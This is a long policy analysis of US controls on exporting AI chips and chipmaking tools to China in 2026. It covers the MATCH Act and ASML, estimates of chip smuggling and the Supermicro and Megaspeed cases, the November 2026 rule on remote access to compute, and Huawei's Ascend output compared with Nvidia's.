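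Congress hadn't passed the act by early December 2026, but it looked likely to. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. His was the last approval the act needed from congressional leaders before it could go into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

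The act's sponsors had to weaken the servicing provision. Earlier drafts would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the current version would require the company to get American permission. If officials refused nearly every request, the effect would be much the same as a ban.

Experts disagree about how much a ban on servicing would achieve. ChinaTalk reports that some expect the machines to stop working within a year without their makers' help. But most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and could go to work for the factories. Spare parts are a bigger problem for the factories, especially the lasers that produce the light. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's Cymer supply these lasers, and it is unclear whether the bill would require them to stop. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to replace some of the lasers. The ban would therefore work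 best if it covered parts as well as engineers.

### The allies' objections

Much of the Dutch opposition is about money. ASML made 33% of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, China's expected 20% share would be about €9 billion a year, so the company could lose most of its Chinese business.

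The loss would hurt ASML less now than a few years ago, because it already expects more orders than it can fill. The House committee also reports that some toolmakers admitted they don't need China for long-term growth. But a customer waiting for an EUV machine may not want an older DUV one, and ASML can't move its service work in China to another country.

The Dutch government also objects to American law governing Dutch companies. In written answers to parliament in May, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), said every country is responsible for its own export rules. Dutch controls follow an EU regulation under which officials treat all countries alike and judge each application on its merits. The American bill would have allies refuse applications to export to China by default.

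Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's rules had "no leakage", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*).

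The bill's supporters reply that American companies have already given up sales that Dutch and Japanese rivals then won, and that allies would get the chance to negotiate first. Both sides could be right about leakage, because Europe may enforce its own rules well, while the House committee's complaint is mostly about sales that those rules allow.

The effect on China's own toolmakers is also in dispute. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales will push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. The House committee replies that in 2015, long before the restrictions, China set targets for making its own DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, and that it may already be spending as much as its toolmakers can use.

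Dassen's argument is stronger for etching and deposition machines than for lithography. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips need, so a ban on foreign ones might mostly bring customers to Chinese suppliers. But the House committee wrote in 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV lithography machine, let alone an EUV one, so Chinese factories would have far more trouble replacing ASML's machines than Tokyo Electron's.

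China could also retaliate. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that a new Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders, including listing companies that help enforce them. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing.

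## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't legally buy the AI chips it wants can still get compute by buying chips smuggled into China or by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet, which is called remote access. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that each route supplies more than a fifth of China's AI compute, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished.

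Diversion, which means sending chips to a buyer or country that American law doesn't allow, has been illegal since the controls began. Renting computing power abroad looked legal until November 2026, when BIS restricted it and claimed that its rules had banned it since 2023.

### The same chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in early 2026 a Malaysian company buys 2,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100. It doesn't need an American licence. It puts 1,000 of them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a company in Beijing, then ships the other 1,000 to the same customer. The customer can train the same model on either set. Shipping the second set to China is a crime, but renting out the first breaks no rule that BIS was enforcing at the time.

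Ownership mattered as well as location. If the Beijing company had bought the first 1,000 chips itself through a Malaysian subsidiary, the seller would have needed a licence, even though the chips, building and user would have been the same. Since October 2023, the rules have covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

The legal reason for this odd result is that export law developed around goods. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting out a chip's output counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies,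 according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Washington can press the Malaysian owner to cut off a tenant, but it can't switch off a smuggled chip in Beijing. Rented chips work just as well as smuggled ones for training models, but they are no use for something like an autonomous weapon, which has to carry its own processor.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

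Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved some 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time, and well above the roughly 380,000 H100e of A800s, H800s and H20s that China bought legally. The smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power rented abroad.

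Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the smuggled total twice, once from chips leaving the supply chain and once from sales in China.

The export-side count starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming a median detection rate of 25%.

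Epoch AI's median for the export side is 530,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, this implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips survive its discounts. Holding that number fixed shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 60% | 217,000 H100e |
| 80% | 163,000 H100e |

The assumed detection rate accounts for most of the spread in Epoch AI's export-side estimate of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI drew on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its main text gives the range of detection rates as 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%.

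The detection rate is especially uncertain because two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged H100e. A 25% rate implies that undetected smuggling was three times as large as detected smuggling, which would take several more operations of that size or a great many small ones. Large operations are probably harder to hide because their orders go through a handful of server makers, which suggests that the true rate is higher and the total lower. But the Supermicro indictment came long after BIS had put shipments to the buyer on hold, so other large investigations may be under way that the public doesn't know about.

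Counting from the Chinese end avoids some of this difficulty, because selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the two lowest numbers gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million, so this count is also very uncertain, though for a different reason. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

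Epoch AI combined the two counts by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Epoch AI then averaged the results from the two sides, giving more weight to the export side. Averaging raised the median to 660,000, because both spreads have a long tail of very high values. It also narrowed the range, because a high draw from one side is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are mostly unrelated. That seems reasonable, because an error about detection by police and reporters doesn't necessarily imply an error about dealers' sales.

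Epoch AI is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its own model doesn't support that much confidence. The export-side count alone gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

Two earlier estimates came out lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024, and ChinaTalk extended its work to 2025. Epoch AI sets them beside its own (90% intervals in brackets):

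| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 H100e (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The totals differ by 47% in H100e but by only 23% in the number of chips, 466,000 against 378,000. Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or similar, which it counts as about 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. There is decent evidence for Epoch AI's assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after smuggled chip in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025.

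The rough agreement between the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of Chinese dealers, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

Smuggled chips can cost Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so $100 million buys chips that would legally cost between $50 million and $67 million. Smuggling also seems to increase when the rules tighten. After Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months, according to the Financial Times.

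### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the trade at billions of dollars. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on.

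That $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought. Prosecutors allege that most of its orders ended up in China, but the indictment gives a specific figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. Epoch AI therefore modelled the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the third defendant is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. The guilty plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but prosecutors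 have yet to prove their case against the other two.

There is less evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are the second-largest item in Epoch AI's count. The gap doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none reached China.

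The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month American agents and Singaporean police inspected one of its sites. Prosecutors then took over, but the statement announces no charges. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. Another of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips.

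BIS listed Megaspeed about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. This round of additions to the Entity List was the first since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A listing is supposed to be faster than a prosecution, because BIS needs to show only a risk, while a prosecutor needs proof. In this case, it took long enough that a company intent on smuggling could have finished before it was listed.

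Prosecutors have brought more chip-smuggling cases. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The increase could reflect better enforcement or more smuggling.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's January 2025 cap on most countries' compute, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was an attempt to deal with both smuggling and rental. It divided the world into three tiers:

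- **Allies.** Companies from the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence for use in those countries. In some cases the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that the promise included renting them out.
- **Most other countries.** Sellers needed licences, and each country had a total allocation measured in TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS uses. Approved licences counted against that total. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a trusted company could apply for its own separate allocation.
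- **Countries under an American arms embargo.** China, Russia and others stayed almost completely cut off.

Malaysia was in the middle tier, so the rule would have capped the number of chips there, whoever rented them. This is a crude way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips, since a hospital in Kuala Lumpur would compete for the same allocation as a company in Beijing. But it is easy to check, because officials only need to count the chips entering the country. American cloud companies could apply for a status that kept their chips out of the national totals, although the rule limited where the companies could put those chips.

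Chip companies and allied governments protested the rule. In May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months.

Shelving the rule let Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad keep growing. The Wall Street Journal blames the shelving for allowing these rentals, which slightly overstates its effect, because the rule had never been in force and companies could already rent chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 chips of the same generation as the B200 in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained their latest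 models in Southeast Asia.

The Tencent deal also shows a weakness in the tiers. Japan was in the top tier and had no ceiling, so only the buyers' promises could have stopped such a deal.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual authorship as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

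The main provision looks past the chip's owner to its user. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is equivalent to only about 300 B200s, at 2.5 H100e each. The 1,000 B200s rented to Beijing in the Malaysian example come to about 40 million TPP, more than three times the limit. INF Tech's chips would be roughly seven times the limit, and Tencent's about fifty times.

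The limit is tiny next to the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips were enough to adjust a leading model but far too few to train a new one. A limit this low makes more sense as protection against companies splitting their rentals among providers. If it were 50,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent just under that from each of several providers and get a great deal of compute.

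Companies can still stay under the limit in some cases by splitting their rentals. The rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that rented 700 H100s from each of 50 unconnected data centres would have 35,000 in total without crossing the limit at any of them. It couldn't easily train one large model without fast links between the sites, but it could serve customers or run many small experiments.

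The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying its chips. Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case.

A second provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. In the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under American export rules. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*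 (2026).

### The exemption and the legal doubts

The licence requirement for data centres doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. BIS argues that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover systems that include generative models, which write text or make images.

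The exemption will be hard to police because ByteDance and Alibaba run recommender systems and also build advanced AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, and a data centre could switch between them overnight. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that applicants must show a data centre does only commercial work that doesn't threaten national security. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, although Tan notes that they have the technical means.

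BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already banned this kind of rental. If so, every data centre that has since rented restricted chips to Chinese companies would have broken it, including those that relied on the bureau's own advice. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about these past deals contestable. They are hard to reconcile with its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, because the bureau wouldn't need a bill expanding export law to cover remote access if it already had that power.

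The House passed a version of the act in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised version before May 2026. The act would settle the legal question and also cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule doesn't cover those, because selling a chip to an American company at home isn't an export. A Chinese company that loses its Malaysian provider could therefore try to rent in Texas. Tan suspects Chinese companies have mostly avoided renting in the United States because American intelligence agencies can see more of what happens there.

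That visibility is also an argument for leaving some rental alone. American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers, so a Chinese company training a model on an American cloud may reveal more than it would by using smuggled chips at home. Tan also warns that Washington can cut off rental only once, and may want to save that threat for a crisis. But saving the threat does nothing to limit Chinese compute in the meantime, and Chinese companies were signing contracts for five to seven years. The case for waiting is weaker because rental has grown beyond the size of INF Tech's deal.

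### Early effects in Malaysia

The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre operator, cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier and gave up its deposit. A person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips. The timing suggests that the rule prompted the cancellation, but Damac hasn't commented.

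Other operators are looking for American customers. Aolani, a Singapore company with about $2.5 billion worth of hardware at the start of 2026, rents chips to ByteDance and probably now needs a licence to continue. It wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Some operators had contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. If many of them do cut off those customers, the rule will reduce China's compute and add to America's. American companies might get the chips at a discount, since few other customers could use so many.

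The rule could also turn rented chips into smuggled ones. Industry officials told the Journal that smaller companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to disappear and send their chips to China. This would be worse for Washington than renting, because it could no longer cut off access to the chips. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which should make it harder for chips to vanish unnoticed. BIS had only just begun taking licence applications in early December, so it was too soon to know how many Chinese customers would lose access.

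### Inspectors and location checks

BIS relies on export control officers at American embassies to check that chips are where their buyers claim. There were eight worldwide in 2025, with only one in Southeast Asia, where companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the money. BIS is adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand.

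More officers will help, but they can verify only what they see. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants misled an officer who came to inspect servers in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The November rule also makes officers' work harder, because they can count the chips in a building but can't see who is using them or for what.

A chip could instead report its own location, for example through the timing of its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. A slow answer proves little, since the network may be busy, and a smuggler could keep the chip offline. But if a chip stopped answering, officials would at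 least know where to send an inspector.

Nvidia has already built software that can indicate which country a chip is in and offers it to customers as an option, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips and make companies report diversion. It has argued more generally that building back doors or remote off-switches into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. That objection is serious for an off-switch but weaker for a location check, which needn't let anyone control the chip. Nvidia's defenders also say it can't keep track of every product after selling it, but its own software makes that harder to accept, at least for new chips.

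By late November 2026, the Chip Security Act was among several bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. It would help mainly against smuggling, because a rented chip in Malaysia would be where its owner says it is and so would pass every location check.

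## China's home-made chips and its limits on mineral exports

Licences, inspectors and location checks only affect chips that come from abroad. Critics of denying China foreign chips argue that it pushes China to make its own, leaving Washington with a stronger competitor it can no longer cut off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says American policy forced his company to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap* (2026).

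Chinese companies are almost certainly working harder on AI chips than they would if they could buy Nvidia's best ones. But a country can get better at making chips and still have less compute than if it had imported them. Denying China those chips backfires only if the extra effort eventually gives it more compute than it lost, or an independence it wouldn't otherwise have sought.

### Beijing's money and buying rules

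China set up a state investment fund for chips, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 and added a second round in 2019, both before the United States restricted AI chip exports in October 2022. Beijing would therefore probably have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did about AI chips, though perhaps less urgently. A third round in 2024 was 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than Congress set aside for American chip factories.

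By 2026, CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, was earning more than it could expect from the state. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that it made a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, after a loss in the same months of 2025. That is nearly two-fifths of the Big Fund's third round. CXMT is building two more factories and seeking funding for a third, and the three together could double its output. Much of the profit comes from the worldwide memory shortage, which AI demand helped cause, so American spending on data centres is indirectly helping to pay for China's replacement for Korean memory.

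Beijing also steers customers towards Chinese chips. Companies need its approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American law allows, and it has discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. IDC, a market research firm, counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei had 28%, and four other Chinese designers had a combined 19%.

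*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the combined Chinese share above half. But chip counts are a poor measure of compute, because an H20 and a smuggled B300 each count as one, and IDC didn't specify which Nvidia chips it had counted. The figures also don't separate the effects of Washington's limits and Beijing's, since both keep Nvidia out. If Beijing would have restricted imports anyway, Huawei would have gained many of these customers without American controls.

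### What Huawei can make in 2026

In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It worked this out mainly from the memory available, since each type of Ascend needs a particular kind:

| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
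| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies the number of chips by each one's rating, about 0.5 H100e for the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C. The total is about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e, in the same year, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Within the study's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6%.

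Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has a lower rating than last year's 910C, partly because it relies much more on processors made by SMIC. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's large processors. SMIC's less mature process produces more defective chips, so Huawei cut the area of each of the chip's two processors from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. The drop is also partly due to the rating method, because the 910C can't work directly with 8-bit numbers and Epoch AI rates it on its 16-bit speed, which overstates its performance on 8-bit work.

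Huawei has also designed its chips to cope with the memory shortage. The 950PR handles the first stage of inference, processing the user's question. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but depends less on memory speed, so slower memory does little harm. Huawei saves the fast memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's home-made AI compute, which would put the total for all Chinese companies at about 1.1 million H100e, under 5% of Nvidia's output.

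Other evidence suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is more likely too high than too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half, so to reach 1.5 million it would have to ship over 60% more in the second half than in the first. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Only about 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced HBM is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. But even if Huawei got no Chinese HBM this year, its total would fall by only about 120,000 H100e, to 760,000.

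### From a shortage of memory to a shortage of performance

Over 40% of the compute Huawei makes this year depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or got from smugglers. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would have made about 120,000 H100 equivalents this year. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times that.

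Epoch AI splits that gap into two parts that multiply together:

Gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

The HBM gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding its HBM production, which SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation, but it must do this mostly by putting more silicon into each package, which raises the cost and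 the risk of defects. The first Ascend to come near the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 should arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200.

Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This probably understates Huawei's total, because it leaves out chips with other memory, like the 950PR, which provide over 40% of this year's compute. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of that kind, but they could change if HBM stays scarce. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for much inference, Huawei would reach about 3% of Nvidia's output.

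Under more favourable assumptions, the gap between Huawei and Nvidia narrows but does not close. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100e. If China's HBM production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

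Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. According to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Huawei has already mass-produced a phone chip that uses this method, the Kirin 9050, and says it has 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor.

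AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier Kirin phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those processors come out good, the same rate of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors good. Both layers of a stack have to work, so about half of the phone stacks would succeed but only about 1% of the AI stacks. Testing each layer before joining them would waste far fewer processors, but Huawei would still lose most of the large ones. It doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to use a similar technique with TSMC's denser circuits.

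### Huawei's faster schedule and the optimistic forecasts

On 17 September 2026, Huawei said that its next Ascend AI chip, the 960DT, would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei also confirmed new chips for 2028 and 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the one before.

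The earlier launch date is good news for Huawei, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory. The system Huawei announced for the 960 also links fewer chips than the one it had planned, as the analyst Rui Ma noted in dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). It links 4,096, while Epoch AI lists 15,488 for the earlier plan.

Some analysts are more hopeful about China's chips than Epoch AI. According to Inc. Russia, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley argues that Huawei is narrowing the gap with Nvidia by building better systems around its chips, and the bank thinks China's AI computing market could reach $96 billion by 2030. Tom's Hardware reports an even more optimistic forecast in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But Chinese companies could gain market share without making more chips if Nvidia stopped selling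 in China.

Chan's point about systems is a stronger objection to Epoch AI's comparison, which is based on each chip's rated speed and leaves out how well chips work together. Huawei's new system connects up to 8,192 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI agrees that this is where Huawei competes best, but chips far apart in Huawei's system have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows them down. Better connections can make weak chips more useful, but Huawei still has too few chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, which is half of all those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

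Huawei's own behaviour also points to a shortage. It has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming scarce components. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He also claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, although he gave no figures and IDC put Nvidia ahead in the first half.

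Denying China Nvidia chips may help Huawei most in software. Nvidia's software is better than Huawei's partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding faults in it for Nvidia to fix. Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips now do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest, but the process has just begun. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

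### Studies of earlier controls

Economists have measured how Chinese companies responded to earlier American restrictions, and their results seem to conflict. The strongest support for the critics comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 rule on goods that could help the Chinese military. BIS proposed restricting 77 types of product, then dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the 59 restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. If the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, then the rule caused any difference that emerged after 2007.

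The affected firms' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the other group. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers didn't fill the gap. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that supplied the restricted products more than quadrupled their patents on related technologies, but from a very low base, with an increase of about 0.07 patents per firm each year.

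These results are less certain than they first appear. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a closely similar firm, patents still rose, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which could use far fewer firms, found no significant rise in total patents either. BIS had also dropped products partly because they mattered less to the military, so the restricted ones may have been those that Beijing most wanted to make at home. China adopted a 15-year plan to develop its own technology in 2006, which could account for some of the increase.

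In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. They identified 182 listed Chinese firms in patent records and compared firms listed from 2013 onwards with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies in fields that supplied ideas to the sanctioned firms patented slightly more, which fits the finding about suppliers after 2007.

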